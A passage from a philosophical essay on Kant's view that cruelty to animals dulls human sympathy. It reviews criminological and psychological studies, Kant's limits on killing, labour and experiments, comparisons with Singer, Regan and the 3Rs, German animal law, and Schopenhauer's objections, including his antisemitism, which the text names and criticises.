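In 1963 John Macdonald, a psychiatrist at the Colorado Psychopathic Hospital, described 100 patients who had threatened to kill someone. He observed that the most sadistic of them had wet the bed after the age of five, set fires and hurt animals as children. This "Macdonald triad" became a popular warning sign for future murderers. Parfitt and Alleyne (2018), in *Not the Sum of Its Parts*, point out that the patients had made threats but had not necessarily acted on them. In 1967 Macdonald himself reported no significant association between committing homicide and any of the three behaviours.

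Other researchers got mixed results. Hellman and Blackman (1966) interviewed 84 psychiatric patients, 31 of whom faced charges for violent or aggressive crimes. About three-quarters of those 31 had shown some or all of the triad as children, compared with 28% of the rest. But Prentky and Carter (1984) studied 206 sex offenders and found no compelling evidence that the triad predicts adult violence, though the behaviours were associated with unstable homes. Parfitt and Alleyne conclude that the triad is more useful as a sign of trouble at home than as a predictor of violence. They do not consider bedwetting a predictor at all, since its causes are mostly physical.

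In several studies, violent offenders were more likely than other offenders to report having been cruel to animals as children. Merz-Perez and Heide interviewed 45 violent and 45 non-violent offenders in 2001, and 56% of the violent offenders said they had been cruel to animals as children, compared with 20% of the others. The psychologist Frank Ascione describes similar studies in a 2001 bulletin for the US Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention (OJJDP). In one South African prison, 63% of the men who had committed crimes of aggression admitted childhood cruelty to animals, compared with about 11% of the other prisoners.

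These studies rely on what prisoners remember and are willing to admit, and many are very small. In 1977, Felthous and Yudowitz compared assaultive and non-assaultive women in a group of 31 prisoners, so few that a handful of answers could change the result. Reviewers disagree about what the study found. According to OJJDP, 36% of the assaultive women and none of the others reported cruelty to animals, while Parfitt and Alleyne write that the two groups did not differ significantly.

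### Animal abusers and their neighbours

Arnold Arluke and colleagues avoided relying on memory by using official records. In a 1999 study, they compared the criminal records of 153 people prosecuted in Massachusetts for deliberate physical cruelty to animals with those of neighbours who had no record of cruelty complaints. They matched each abuser with a neighbour of the same age, sex and social class. The abusers were more likely to have committed violent crimes, but they were also more likely to have committed property, drug and public-order offences. According to MSPCA's *About the Link*, a summary by the animal welfare society whose files the researchers used, the abusers were five times as likely as their neighbours to have a violent offence and four times as likely to have a property offence.

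Arluke and colleagues also found that animal abuse was no more likely to precede a violent crime than to follow one. This contradicts an early news report, Animal People's *Animal /child abuse* (1997), which had stated that the crimes against animals usually came first. However, as Parfitt and Alleyne note, the researchers had no access to criminal records from before the age of 17, so they could have missed childhood cruelty to animals that preceded the violence.

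There is some evidence that cruelty to animals often starts early. Parents of children with serious conduct problems typically said it began at about age six and a half, before bullying, vandalism or firesetting. But the cruelty may be an early symptom of the same underlying problem rather than a cause of the later behavior.

The graduation hypothesis also predicts that cruelty leads to violence in particular. Walters tested this in 2013 with two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. In the first, covering fourteen studies, violent prisoners and patients were more likely than non-violent ones to have a history of cruelty to animals. But the two groups also differed in ways the original researchers had not controlled for. In the second, covering five other studies, cruelty correlated as strongly with non-violent offending as with violent offending, at least among males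 and in samples of both sexes. Faunalytics' *Animal Crime Demographics* summarises an analysis of Chicago arrests that fits this result. When people arrested for crimes against animals faced other charges at the same time, these were mostly for drugs and other non-violent offences.

Campaigners have largely accepted this. The Animal Legal Defense Fund urges readers to take cruelty to animals seriously in its factsheet *Animal Cruelty’s Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024), but acknowledges that most research treats it as one antisocial behaviour among several.

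Walters's result counts more against the graduation hypothesis than against Kant. Theft and fraud also have victims, and someone with less sympathy might be more willing to commit them. But a loss of sympathy less clearly explains drug offences, and general antisocial conduct explains the whole pattern more simply.

### Following offenders over time

Studies that follow people forward in time are better suited to the question. Rice and Harris traced 208 men who had set fires and had since left a maximum-security psychiatric hospital. A childhood history of cruelty to animals predicted both violent and non-violent new offences, although the statistical evidence was stronger for violence. The researchers took the childhood histories from patient records instead of asking the men to recall them.

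Walters came closer to testing Kant's middle step, that cruelty to animals makes people callous, in *Testing the Direct, Indirect, and Moderated Effects of Childhood Animal Cruelty* (2014), which uses repeated interviews with 1,336 young offenders. Those who had been cruel to animals went on to offend more than the rest, and this held equally for aggressive crimes and crimes committed for money. Callousness and hostility accounted statistically for part of the connection. One would expect this if cruelty had made the young people callous, but also if callous children are more likely to hurt animals to begin with, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations.

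Offenders are an unusual group, and a representative sample could give different results. Pacific Standard's *Does Being Cruel to Animals as a Kid Predict Later Criminal Behavior?* reports on a study in which Kelly Knight, Colter Ellis and Sara Simmons followed a nationally representative sample of US families over the years. They asked how many children are cruel to animals and whether cruelty passes from one generation to the next. These questions bear more on the role of the family than on how being cruel affects the child.

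### Why most abusers are not violent

Animal abusers can be five times as likely as their neighbours to commit violent crimes even if most of them never do. Animal People reported that 38% of the 153 abusers in the Massachusetts study had committed such crimes, so about 95 had not. If the fivefold difference is right, about 8% of their neighbours had. The abusers' cases were also serious enough to reach a prosecutor.

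The proportions are probably more lopsided for ordinary childhood cruelty. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 boys have been cruel to animals, that 4% of the other 900 later commit a violent crime, and that the cruel boys are five times as likely to do so.

| | Later violent | Never violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel to animals | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Not cruel to animals | 36 | 864 | 900 |
| Total | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |

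A school that treated every cruel boy as a future criminal would be wrong about 80 of the 100. It would also miss 36 of the 56 who do become violent, because there are so many more boys in the second row. These numbers are invented, but even among 354 serial murderers, Wright and Hensley (2003) found a known history of cruelty to animals in only 75, or 21%.

None of this refutes Kant. Cruelty to animals could make people more likely to be violent even if most people who are cruel to animals never are, just as smoking causes lung cancer though most smokers never get it. But the evidence does show that cruelty is a poor basis for predicting what a particular person will do. It also shows that someone like the nurse who torments frogs but is patient with people need not be a rare exception, at least if we judge by convictions for violent crime, which are a crude measure of sympathy.

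### Pets in violent homes

Research on domestic violence shows the clearest overlap between harm to animals and harm to people. *Animal-Inclusive Protection Order Statutes*, a 2025 paper, reports that in early studies of US women's shelters, between 25% and 86% of women said their abuser had also harmed or threatened their animals. In a later study of 17 Canadian shelters, the figure was 89%. These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because some people in homes without domestic violence also hurt pets. Ascione compared 100 women in shelters with 117 women who had not suffered domestic violence, all of whom had pets. In the shelter group, 54% said their partner had hurt or killed a pet, compared with 5% in the other group. *Animal Abuse as an Indicator of Domestic Violence* (2022) cites an Australian comparison with a wider gap, 53% compared with none.

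This is strong evidence that the same men hurt animals and women, but it gives little support to the sympathy premise, because the man often hurts the pet to hurt or control the woman. *Integrating animal cruelty exposure into person-centered models of childhood adversity* (2025) describes such cruelty as a tactic of control and punishment within the family. A man who kills his wife's cat to frighten her has already turned against her, and he chooses the cat because he understands what it means to her. His violence towards her explains his cruelty to the animal, the reverse of what Kant's argument requires.

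The behavior of children in these homes is better evidence for a common cause. Ascione had earlier interviewed 38 women in a shelter, and 32% of the mothers among them said their children had hurt or killed a pet. Sexually abused children are also more likely than others to be cruel to animals. Ordinary corporal punishment may matter too. When Clifton Flynn surveyed 267 US undergraduates, 57% of the men whose fathers had hit them in adolescence said they had abused animals, compared with 23% of the other men.

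The overlap also appears outside shelters and clinics. *Childhood Experiences of Companion Animal Abuse and its Co-Occurrence with Domestic Abuse* (2022) reports on a large national survey of Norwegian adolescents in which 4% said that an adult at home had harmed a pet. These adolescents were much more likely to have suffered psychological violence themselves. *Childhood exposure to interpersonal and animal-directed violence* (2026) treats seeing an animal hurt as one of several threats that tend to occur together in a child's life. Recent work of this kind mostly examines what happens to children who witness cruelty, whereas Kant's premise concerns the person who commits it.

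### Slaughterhouses and crime

Kant's remark about English butchers concerned lawful killing, not cruelty. The novelist Upton Sinclair similarly suggested in *The Jungle* that men who crack the heads of animals all day in the Chicago stockyards get into the habit and practise on their friends and families. If so, slaughterhouse towns should have more violence than other factory towns.

Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009), in *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, tested this link with data from 581 rural US counties for the years 1994 to 2002. They compared each county with itself as the number of slaughterhouse workers changed, and controlled for unemployment, poverty, migration and the number of young men. They also looked at five other industries, including steel forging and industrial laundries, which have similar workforces or conditions but do not involve killing. Counties had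 more arrests and more reported crimes when they had more slaughterhouse workers. An average plant of 175 workers added about 2 points to an index of arrests that otherwise stood at 69. None of the other industries had a significant effect on this index.

The results for particular crimes are less consistent. Between 1994 and 1997, having more slaughterhouse workers was associated with more arrests in total and more arrests for violence. Over the whole period, those associations disappeared. More workers were instead associated with more arrests for rape and other sex offences, but with fewer *reports* of rape and fewer arrests for offences against the family. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspect that the later figures are less reliable because the official statistics began to include small custom slaughterers in 1998. They may be right, but with eleven crime measures and two periods, a few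 significant results could also arise by chance.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Fitzgerald and colleagues write that 4,000 slaughterhouse workers would raise total arrests by about 2%, but this is apparently an arithmetic error. In their model, each worker raises arrests by about 0.045%, which compounds to roughly 8% for an average plant and a sixfold increase for 4,000 workers. The 8% rise is believable, but the model is probably inaccurate for the largest plants, since a sixfold increase is implausible.

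Other studies have produced conflicting results. *The Slaughterhouse, Social Disorganization, And Violent Crime In Rural Communities* reports higher total arrests, and more arrests for rape and for offences against the family, in counties with a slaughterhouse. Fitzgerald and colleagues found the opposite for family offences over the full period. Artz, Orazem and Otto compared counties with and without a meatpacking plant in 2007 and found no effect on crime rates.

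County figures also don't identify the offenders, as Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge. They might be slaughterhouse workers or other residents of a town that has grown too fast. Studies of the workers themselves help a little. Jessica Slade and Emma Alleyne reviewed fourteen such studies in *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment* (2023) and found that workers had higher rates of depression and anxiety, and attitudes more supportive of violence. They found some evidence of a link between slaughterhouse work and sexual offending, but none for violent crime in general.

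Depression in slaughterhouse workers may suggest that they have not become callous, since a worker who is distressed by the killing still has sympathy for the animals. Low pay, injuries and exhausting shifts could also explain much of the distress, and people with few other choices are more likely to take such jobs. So there is some evidence that slaughter work is bad for the people who do it, but little evidence for Kant's explanation that it hardens them.

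### Teaching kindness

The claim that kindness to animals makes people kinder to one another is easier to test than the claim that cruelty to animals makes them crueler. Researchers can teach some children to be kind to animals and compare them with children who were not taught this, but they cannot ethically train children to be cruel.

Ascione's *Enhancing Children's Attitudes about the Humane Treatment of Animals* (1992) reports an experiment in which some primary school classes followed a year-long programme about the care and treatment of animals and others did not. The results varied with age and were clearest in the fourth grade, where children who had followed the programme showed kinder attitudes to animals and scored higher on a questionnaire about empathy with people. Ascione and Claudia Weber tested these children again a year later and found that the difference had lasted.

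This is some of the best evidence for Kant, because the children's lessons came first and the comparison classes rule out many other explanations. But the researchers measured what children wrote on a questionnaire, and a year of lessons about kindness might teach them which answers adults like. The children were also in ordinary classrooms and were not the ones most likely to hurt animals. *Harnessing RSPCA Stakeholder Expertise to Co-Produce a Complex Intervention* (2025) describes Breaking the Chain, a new programme for children who have already hurt animals. The programme's designers drew on interviews with animal welfare staff, which cannot show whether it changes how the children treat people.

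### Which of Kant's links the evidence supports

Elizabeth Paul's *Empathy with Animals and with Humans* (2000) surveyed 514 adults in Scotland to examine whether sympathy with animals and sympathy with people go together, as Kant assumes. People who felt more for animals also tended to feel more for people, but the correlation was modest, and many scored high on one and low on the other. The two kinds of sympathy therefore seem to overlap only partly, so cruelty could damage one and largely spare the other.

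The next link, that cruelty dulls sympathy, has the least direct support. Callousness is common among people who hurt animals and among violent offenders, but none of these studies measured a person's sympathy before and after he was first cruel, so we can't tell whether the cruelty or the callousness caused the other. Ascione's experiment makes it somewhat more likely that treating animals differently can change how a child feels about people, but he studied kindness, and cruelty may not have an equal and opposite effect.

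There is good evidence that people who are cruel to animals treat other people worse on average. There is much less evidence that the cruelty causes this, and violent homes and general antisocial conduct probably explain a large part of the difference. Kant may still be right that the cruelty contributes, since hurting a dog could further harden a boy from a violent home.

Crime statistics are less directly relevant to section 17 than to the lectures, because the duty to oneself in section 17 depends mainly on the claim that cruelty dulls the agent's sympathy. Researchers have tested that claim the least.

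## What Kant permits: killing, labour and experiments

Kant assumed a link between cruelty and callousness and drew practical rules from it. In section 17 he permits people to kill animals, make them work and sometimes experiment on them, with a limit on each. Some modern Kantians think these limits protect animals nearly as well as rival theories would, but whether they are right depends on how we read a few short phrases.

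### Killing

Kant allows people to kill animals quickly and without pain, but he does not say for what purposes. Korsgaard (2005) points out in *Fellow Creatures* that Kant mentions eating animals only indirectly, when he tells his students about English butchers and juries. He presumably had food in mind, but a farmer who kills an animal this way only to clear space in his barn also meets the condition. Unless the animal has earned its keep by long service, all that matters is how it dies, not how many years of life it loses.

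Korsgaard takes Kant to forbid killing for sport, as does Cholbi in *A direct Kantian duty to animals*. The evidence for this is thin. In Infield's translation of the lectures, Kant discusses experiments on living animals and then adds that "any such cruelty for sport" is unjustifiable. That covers a man who hurts animals for amusement, but not obviously a hunter who kills a deer with one shot. Still, Kant praises Leibniz for sparing a worm he had no reason to destroy, so Kant would probably have thought badly of someone who killed animals only for fun.

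### Labour

People may also make animals work, but not beyond their strength. Kant adds that human beings have to put up with such work themselves, which Korsgaard thinks sounds vaguely like the golden rule. A ploughman who works ten hours a day in the field may presumably make his ox do the same, if the ox is strong enough.

This limit concerns only exertion. Kant's remark about work would allow a pony to spend its whole life underground without daylight, company or rest, provided the coal it hauls is well within its strength. He took a wider view in his lectures of 1793–94, where he objects to people who let animals suffer distress, which covers neglect as well as overwork. He also mentions with some approval that the Athenians punished anyone who let an old workhorse starve.

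### Experiments

Kant's rule about experiments is the hardest to interpret. He calls painful experiments abhorrent when people carry them out "for the sake of mere speculation" and could achieve their goal without them. Korsgaard notes that it is unclear whether an experiment is wrong only if it has both faults, a purely theoretical aim and needless pain, or whether either one is enough.

| | A painless way to the same end exists | No painless way exists |
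|---|---|---|
| The aim is mere speculation | Wrong on both readings | Wrong only if one fault is enough |
| The aim is useful | Wrong only if one fault is enough | Permitted on both readings |

More plausibly, either fault alone makes an experiment wrong. A researcher who hurts animals when a painless method would do causes needless pain, which Kant's general ban on cruelty already forbids. In the lectures, Kant says that people who experiment on living animals can justify their cruelty because animals are man's instruments. But he also calls their aim praiseworthy and says that the same cruelty for sport cannot be justified, which suggests that the aim matters too. By "speculation" Kant usually means theoretical inquiry, not idle curiosity, so on this reading he would forbid some basic science. An anatomist who cut into living dogs just to learn how nerves work would be acting wrongly even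 if he had no other way to find out.

On either reading, a good purpose and no more pain than necessary are enough. Camenzind points out that a utilitarian, who judges acts by how they affect the interests of everyone concerned, would accept both conditions but add a third, that the benefit must outweigh the harm to the animals. If a company could shorten the common cold by an hour only by causing 500 dogs severe pain, Kant's rule would allow the experiment, because the purpose is useful and the pain is unavoidable.

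Kant could reply that an hour's relief is too small a benefit to count as a good purpose, and Camenzind takes him to require an important benefit. But this only sets a minimum. Once an experiment meets it, any amount of suffering is acceptable as long as it is necessary. Kant has no reason to compare the suffering with the benefit, because in his theory the dogs' pain does not matter in itself.

### Whether Kant should have permitted painful experiments

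Camenzind argues in a separate paper that Kant's own principles condemn agonising experiments, even when they serve a morally required purpose. The duty not to be cruel to animals is a perfect duty to oneself, and Kant does not let people break such duties to achieve good results. He would not let a doctor lie to raise money for a hospital, so it is unclear why he would let the doctor torment dogs to find a cure.

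Animal experiments are harder for Kant to justify in 1797 than in his lectures of the 1770s. In the lectures, the experimenter has a duty to mankind not to become callous, and he can answer that mankind gains more from his discoveries than it loses from his callousness. In 1797 he owes this duty to himself, so he cannot release himself from it by pointing to benefits for other people.

Camenzind's objection seems sound. Kant's best answer is that a necessary experiment isn't cruel, just as surgeons before anaesthetics caused agony without being cruel. But in the lectures he says that experimenters on living animals do act cruelly. Even if he didn't call them cruel, the difficulty would remain, because he objects to cruelty on the grounds that it weakens people's sympathy. An experimenter who cuts into a conscious dog every morning has to ignore its cries whatever he hopes to discover, and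 unlike a surgeon, he is not helping the one he hurts. A good purpose might protect his sympathy anyway, but Kant would need to show that it does, and he doesn't try.

### Four modern cases

We can see how much Kant's limits achieve by comparing them with three later standards.

- The Australian philosopher Peter Singer, a utilitarian, holds that we must give equal consideration to the similar interests of humans and animals. Camenzind quotes his slogan that "an interest is an interest", whoever has it.
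- Tom Regan holds that animals have inherent value and an equal right to respectful treatment. As Camenzind explains, this rules out all animal farming, recreational hunting and invasive experiments.
- The *3Rs*, which William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959, apply only to experiments. Researchers must *replace* animals where another method exists, *reduce* the number they use to what is necessary, and *refine* their procedures to cause as little harm as possible.

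The table gives the likely verdict of each standard on a painless slaughter, an intensive chicken shed and two safety tests.

| Case | Kant | Singer | Regan | 3Rs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smallholder painlessly kills a pig for meat | Permitted | Depends on the interests involved | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| A company raises chickens in dark, crowded sheds | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not applicable |
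| A company tests a new medicine for toxicity on rats | Permitted if the pain is necessary | Depends on harm and benefit | Forbidden | Permitted if it meets all three conditions |
| A company tests a new mascara on rabbits' eyes | Probably forbidden | Almost certainly forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted if it meets all three conditions |

Kant and Regan disagree most sharply about slaughtering a pig for food. For Kant, the pig's interest in living is irrelevant, while Regan holds that killing it violates its right to life even if it feels nothing. Singer has to compare the pig's interest in living with what people gain from eating pork instead of something else. He has also taken seriously the idea that an animal with no sense of its own future can be replaced by an equally happy one, in which case painless slaughter might do no overall harm.

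In *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory*, Chignell (2020) imagines a fast-food company of that name whose managers believe they have no direct duties to animals. Its suppliers obey the rules that protect workers and human health, but they keep their birds in dark, crowded sheds and battery cages, clip their beaks and kill them with automated throat-cutters. The company's name is a little unfair to Kant, because the managers respect their duties to other people but forget the duty they owe to themselves not to be cruel. Kant makes no exception for cruelty that lowers the price of meat. His limit on labour may also apply if farmers breed hens to lay so many eggs that their bones become brittle.

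The verdict is still less secure than it looks, because Kant's argument depends on people becoming used to an animal's pain. A highly automated shed needs few workers, and its managers may never see a bird. If the only objection is that cruelty dulls human sympathy, automation makes the shed less objectionable even though the birds suffer just as much. Customers could likewise protect their sympathy by choosing not to learn how the birds live.

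Kantians can reply that the industry also harms its workers, but this doesn't apply to a shed that has hardly any workers. A more promising reply is that people who get used to ignoring suffering they pay for will probably ignore human suffering too. This applies to both managers and customers, but it adds another psychological claim to an argument that already lacks direct evidence.

Suppose a company must find out what dose of a new heart drug is poisonous, has no other way to do so, and uses as few rats and causes as little pain as it can. The test then meets both Kant's conditions and the 3Rs. Regan would forbid it despite its good purpose. Singer would probably allow it if the drug would save many lives, and forbid it if the drug were only marginally better than one already on sale. Camenzind notes that most European rules on animal experiments now require a similar comparison of harm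 and benefit. On this point the rules are closer to Singer's view than to Kant's.

Kant's rule gives a clear answer about the mascara test only if one fault is enough to condemn an experiment. The test isn't speculation, since the company wants to sell a product. But it is unnecessary, because the company can already make safe mascara from known ingredients. The company might answer that its end is to sell *this* ingredient, and that it needs the test to do so. Kant gives no rule for how to describe an end, and a company that describes its end narrowly enough can make almost any test count as necessary. The lectures may offer a better reason to forbid the test. If Kant's contrast between research and sport means that an experiment's aim must be praiseworthy, a new shade of mascara hardly qualifies.

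Kant's view only partly matches Russell and Burch's 3Rs, although Camenzind says that Kant agrees with them. Kant asks whether an experiment's purpose is good, which the 3Rs do not cover. Russell and Burch also tell researchers to use fewer animals, which Kant does not mention. His phrase about reaching the end without painful experiments covers replacement and part of refinement, since a researcher could avoid a painful experiment by using no animals or by making the procedure painless.

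### How close Kant comes to his rivals

Several Kantians think that Kant's view differs little in practice from its rivals. In *Animal Suffering and Moral Salience* (2018), Altman lists himself and Patrick Kain as defenders of Kant's indirect view. In work that Camenzind quotes, Altman discusses meat-eating for pleasure, working animals, sport hunting, experiments, and lifeboats that cannot hold everyone. He concludes that the implications of Kant's position in these cases do not contradict theories of animal rights and animal welfare. Kain writes in *Duties regarding animals* (2010) that it is not clear that Kant demands "much less regard" for animals, at a fundamental level, than many of his rivals do. Federica Basaglia considers Kant's position on experiments similar in strength to Singer's. Denis argues that Kant goes further than the utilitarians, because the duties he describes extend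 to creatures as small as insects.

Camenzind answers that killing, confinement and harmful research all remain permissible in principle. The examples of the pig and the medicine support Camenzind against Altman, because Kant permits what Regan's theory forbids. Basaglia's comparison with Singer fails because Kant does not weigh harm against benefit. Denis's point about insects, made in 2000, is also weaker now because researchers take the possibility that insects are sentient more seriously. If insects are sentient, utilitarians must count their interests too. Kant, by contrast, never held that the worm's own interests gave Leibniz a reason to put it back.

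Camenzind also objects to Altman's statement that human interests do not automatically trump those of animals. He says that for Kant, animals' interests do not count morally at all, so nothing can trump them or be weighed against them. This is the main difference between Kant and his rivals, and it makes Kain's claim hard to defend at the fundamental level.

Kain's view is more defensible as a claim about practice, at least if the comparison is with ordinary welfare law. Camenzind himself grants that no current welfare law goes as far as Kant does in asking owners to be grateful to old horses and dogs.

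Kant's theory is also stricter than Singer's in one respect. Basaglia counts it as an advantage of Kant's theory that a majority's interests cannot override a minority's, as they can in utilitarianism. If a large crowd enjoyed watching men torment a bull, a utilitarian would have to count the crowd's pleasure. The size of the crowd is irrelevant for Kant, because each person who torments the bull violates a duty to himself, even though he owes the bull nothing.

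The number of animals involved also supports Kant's defenders. Chignell cites a United Nations figure of 66 billion chickens slaughtered worldwide in 2017. If Kant's argument condemns intensive sheds, he agrees with Singer and Regan about a very large share of the animals people raise, even if he disagrees with them about a smallholder's pig. But this agreement requires the sympathy premise to apply to people who rarely see the birds, and the premise is weakest for them.

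### Vegetarianism

Baranzke points out that Kant was not a vegetarian and never recommended a vegetarian diet. But Cholbi reports in *A direct Kantian duty to animals* that Denis and Dan Egonsson (in *Kant's vegetarianism*, 1997) both support the view that Kant's position condemns modern factory farming. Where nearly all the meat on sale comes from such farms, a person who refused to support them would eat very little meat. This objection concerns how farmers treat animals, so Kant's section 17 gives nobody a reason not to eat the smallholder's pig if it lived well and died without pain.

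Even if farmers act wrongly, it takes a further argument to show that their customers do too. In Chignell's example, one region of the company orders a million chickens a month, enough for 20 million sandwiches. It reduces the order only if monthly demand falls below 19.9 million sandwiches, which has not happened in ten years. A customer who gives up chicken therefore almost certainly saves no birds. This is awkward for utilitarians, who judge the purchase by its effects. They can reply that even a tiny chance of triggering a cut of 5,000 birds is worth taking, but steady demand makes that chance very small.

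A duty to oneself does not depend on whether a boycott works. If buying the sandwich makes the customer more callous or shows contempt for his own humanity, it is wrong even though the company would have killed the same number of birds without him. Kant's theory may therefore support a stricter rule for shoppers than Singer's does. But it is difficult to show that eating a sandwich makes anyone callous, since the customer does not have to get used to the birds' screams. The argument is most convincing when the customer knows how the birds live and deliberately puts it out of his mind.

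### Kant and animal protection law

Baranzke writes that Kant influenced the development of animal protection law in nineteenth-century Germany as much as the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham did in Britain. Legislators in the German states drew on Kant's remarks when they wrote their first animal protection laws. But they took up the old argument that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people, and ignored his claim that we owe it to ourselves not to be cruel. DRZE also says that early animal protection laws were based on this argument, which it calls the brutalisation argument.

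Kant himself proposed no such laws. Korsgaard explains that in his theory the state may use force only to stop people from interfering with one another's freedom. Animals don't have the kind of freedom that rights protect, and the law treats them as property, which matches their moral status as mere means. A man who torments his own dog violates a duty to himself, but the state can't enforce that duty because he interferes with nobody else's freedom.

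This probably explains why lawmakers preferred the argument that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. A government can more easily justify punishing a man who endangers others than one who has failed in a duty to himself. But the argument fits Kant's theory of law badly, since someone who whips a horse has not yet harmed any person and may never. Kant's approving remark about the Athenians and their old workhorses suggests that he did not object to such punishments as firmly as his theory would require.

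The German penal code of 1871 shows what indirect protection meant in practice. It punished people who maliciously tormented or brutally mistreated animals, but only if they did so in public or in a way that caused offence. It did not apply to a carter who beat his horse behind a closed barn door with nobody there to be offended. Germany dropped the requirement of publicity or offence in 1933.

Lawmakers have since moved further towards protecting animals for their own sake. Camenzind lists changes to the civil codes of Austria in 1988, Germany in 1990 and Switzerland in 2003, all of which now state that animals are not things, the category in which Kant, following Roman law, had placed them. Under the Swiss Animal Protection Act of 2005, a person who uses an animal excessively as an instrument disregards its *dignity*, unless overriding interests justify the use. Swiss law thus extends Kant's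 vocabulary to animals, which he had excluded, and also requires a weighing of interests that he left out.

Baranzke argues that a legislature could go further and make animals legal persons, since the law already treats corporations as persons. But Baranzke thinks such rights would always be human decisions to restrain ourselves, unlike the natural rights that Kant attributes to people. Camenzind adds that the new status has so far changed little for animals. One reason is that the German civil code still applies the rules about things to animals wherever no special rule exists, so a farmer can buy, own and sell a pig much as he would a tractor.

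## Schopenhauer's objection and the replies to it

The best-known critic of Kant's view of animals is Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860), a German philosopher who adopted much of Kant's theory of knowledge but rejected most of his ethics. He made his criticism in an essay written in 1839 for a Royal Danish Society of Sciences prize competition and translated into English in 1903 as *The Basis of Morality*. His was the only entry, but the society refused him the prize, partly because of his rude remarks about other philosophers.

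### Pity for practice

In section 8 of the essay, Schopenhauer quotes Kant's sentence about cruelty dulling sympathy and concludes that, on Kant's view, we are to pity animals only "for the sake of practice". He says the animal becomes a "pathological phantom" on which we train our sympathy for people. A phantom in this sense is a dummy that medical students practise on, handling it gently for the sake of future patients and not because they owe it anything. Schopenhauer objects that Kant treats the carter's horse like the dummy, although the horse is in pain.

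Schopenhauer's image of practice is somewhat unfair, because section 17 requires the carter to preserve his sympathy, not to exercise it on horses. "Practice" better describes Kant's lectures, where the master who rewards his old dog cultivates his duties to people, but Schopenhauer could not have read them because they did not appear in print until 1924. Schopenhauer also claims that Kant's view would let people whip animals to death as they struggle with heavy quarry carts, but Kant's limit on labour forbids this. The complaint still holds, though, because Kant values the carter's sympathy for what it does for people, whether the carter is training it or only preserving it.

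In the same section, Schopenhauer attacks the special rank Kant gives persons. He argues that an end is something somebody wants, so an "end in itself" makes no more sense than an "uncle in oneself". Likewise, a thing has worth only to someone and in comparison with something else. If he is right, persons have no absolute worth, so animals cannot rank below them for lacking it.

The *Groundwork* offers an answer at 4:437, where Kant says that rational nature is an end we must never act against, rather than one to bring about. A child asleep in the road limits what a carter may do, whatever his aim, so the child can be an end in this sense without being anybody's goal. But a dog asleep in the road could limit him in the same way. Kant's answer makes sense of the idea of an end in itself, but it does not show that only rational beings are such ends.

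### Whether anyone can owe himself a duty

Kant's mature view depends on duties to oneself, and Schopenhauer denies in section 5 that such duties exist. He does not mention animals there, but if he is right, the carter has nobody left to owe his duty to.

Schopenhauer assumes that every duty rests either on right or on love. He argues that a man cannot violate his own rights, because he does willingly whatever he does to himself, and in law no one is injured by what he consents to. A man also needs no duty to love himself, because he already does, and the commandment to love one's neighbour as oneself takes this self-love as its standard. Schopenhauer cites Kant's own remark that whatever everyone inevitably wants does not fall under the concept of duty. He concludes that most supposed duties to oneself are rules of prudence or hygiene.

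The argument about love does not apply to section 17, because everyone inevitably wants his own happiness, and a carter who enjoys whipping his horse may be happy without his sympathy and have no wish to keep it. The argument about consent is harder to answer. Kant holds that the carter's rational nature has authority over his wishes, so wanting to whip the horse does not release him from the duty. Schopenhauer cannot accept this because he thinks that a human being is primarily will and that reason only serves it, as Welchman explains in *Schopenhauer's Moral Philosophy*. The dispute therefore depends on whether reason can command the will, which section 5 does not settle.

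Even if duties to oneself are possible, Schopenhauer has another objection. He holds that an action has moral worth only if its ultimate motive is someone else's good, and he counts a man who acts well in order to perfect himself as an egoist. By this standard, a carter who puts down his whip to preserve his character does nothing of moral worth. Kantians can fairly reply that the carter is not being selfish, because the character he preserves leads him to treat other people better, but this reply still doesn't make the horse's good part of his motive.

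### Compassion for animals

In his own theory, Schopenhauer recognises only three basic motives: egoism, which seeks one's own good; malice, which seeks harm to others; and compassion, which seeks the good of others. He thinks experience shows that some actions have moral worth. Since neither egoism nor malice can give an action moral worth, he concludes that these actions must come from compassion. By compassion he means sharing another's suffering so directly that it moves us as our own would, while we remain aware that the other is the one suffering. Compassion may only restrain us from doing harm, which he calls justice, or it may move us to help, which he calls loving-kindness.

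As a test, Schopenhauer imagines two young men, Caius and Titus, who each plan to murder a rival in love and then decide against it. Caius says that the principle he would have acted on could not serve as a law for all rational beings, or gives a reason taken from another philosopher. Titus says that while making his preparations he realized what was about to happen to his rival, and pitied him. Schopenhauer asks which of them is the better man.

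In section 19, Schopenhauer counts it as a merit of his theory that it protects animals directly. An animal's suffering can move us as a person's can, so we need no argument about how that suffering affects people. He bases this on his view that humans and animals are essentially the same. Both have the same will, by which he means a striving that underlies all life, not conscious choice. He thinks they differ only in intellect, because the human brain is larger. He reminds those who despise animals that the dog's mother suckled it just as theirs suckled them.

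Schopenhauer also says that anyone who denies animals self-consciousness would learn better in the claws of a tiger, since the tiger plainly distinguishes itself from its prey. This argument is weaker. Kant grants that animals perceive and want things. He denies only that they can think "I", and a tiger does not need that thought to attack someone.

Schopenhauer gives the sameness of humans and animals a metaphysical basis. He accepts Kant's doctrine that space and time belong only to how things appear to us. Since only space and time separate one individual from another, he infers that reality itself is undivided, and that a compassionate person recognises himself in whoever suffers. Welchman reports that Schopenhauer's follower August Becker was the first to object that if the sufferer is really me, I help him for my own sake, and compassion is egoism. This is a problem for a critic of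 Kant, because the carter would then be sparing the horse for the carter's sake. But Schopenhauer offers the metaphysics as an optional appendix, and his case for animals needs only the claims that they suffer and that their suffering can move us.

In practice Schopenhauer permits much the same things as Kant. He allows people to eat meat and to make animals work, and objects only to excessive toil. He argues that the capacity for pain increases with intelligence, so people in the cold north would suffer more without meat than an animal does from a quick death it does not foresee, which he would make easier still with chloroform. Unlike Kant, he weighs the animal's pain against the human's, though neither of them counts the years of life the animal loses. Kant's permission does not depend on need, but Schopenhauer's should lapse wherever people can live comfortably without meat, as most northern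 Europeans now can.

### Schopenhauer's claims about Judaism

Schopenhauer blames Judaism for Europe's treatment of animals, in antisemitic language. He calls the denial of duties to animals a Western barbarism that comes from Judaism, and he writes that anyone who cannot see the likeness between humans and animals must be "chloroformed" by the *foetor Judaicus*, an old slander about how Jews smell.

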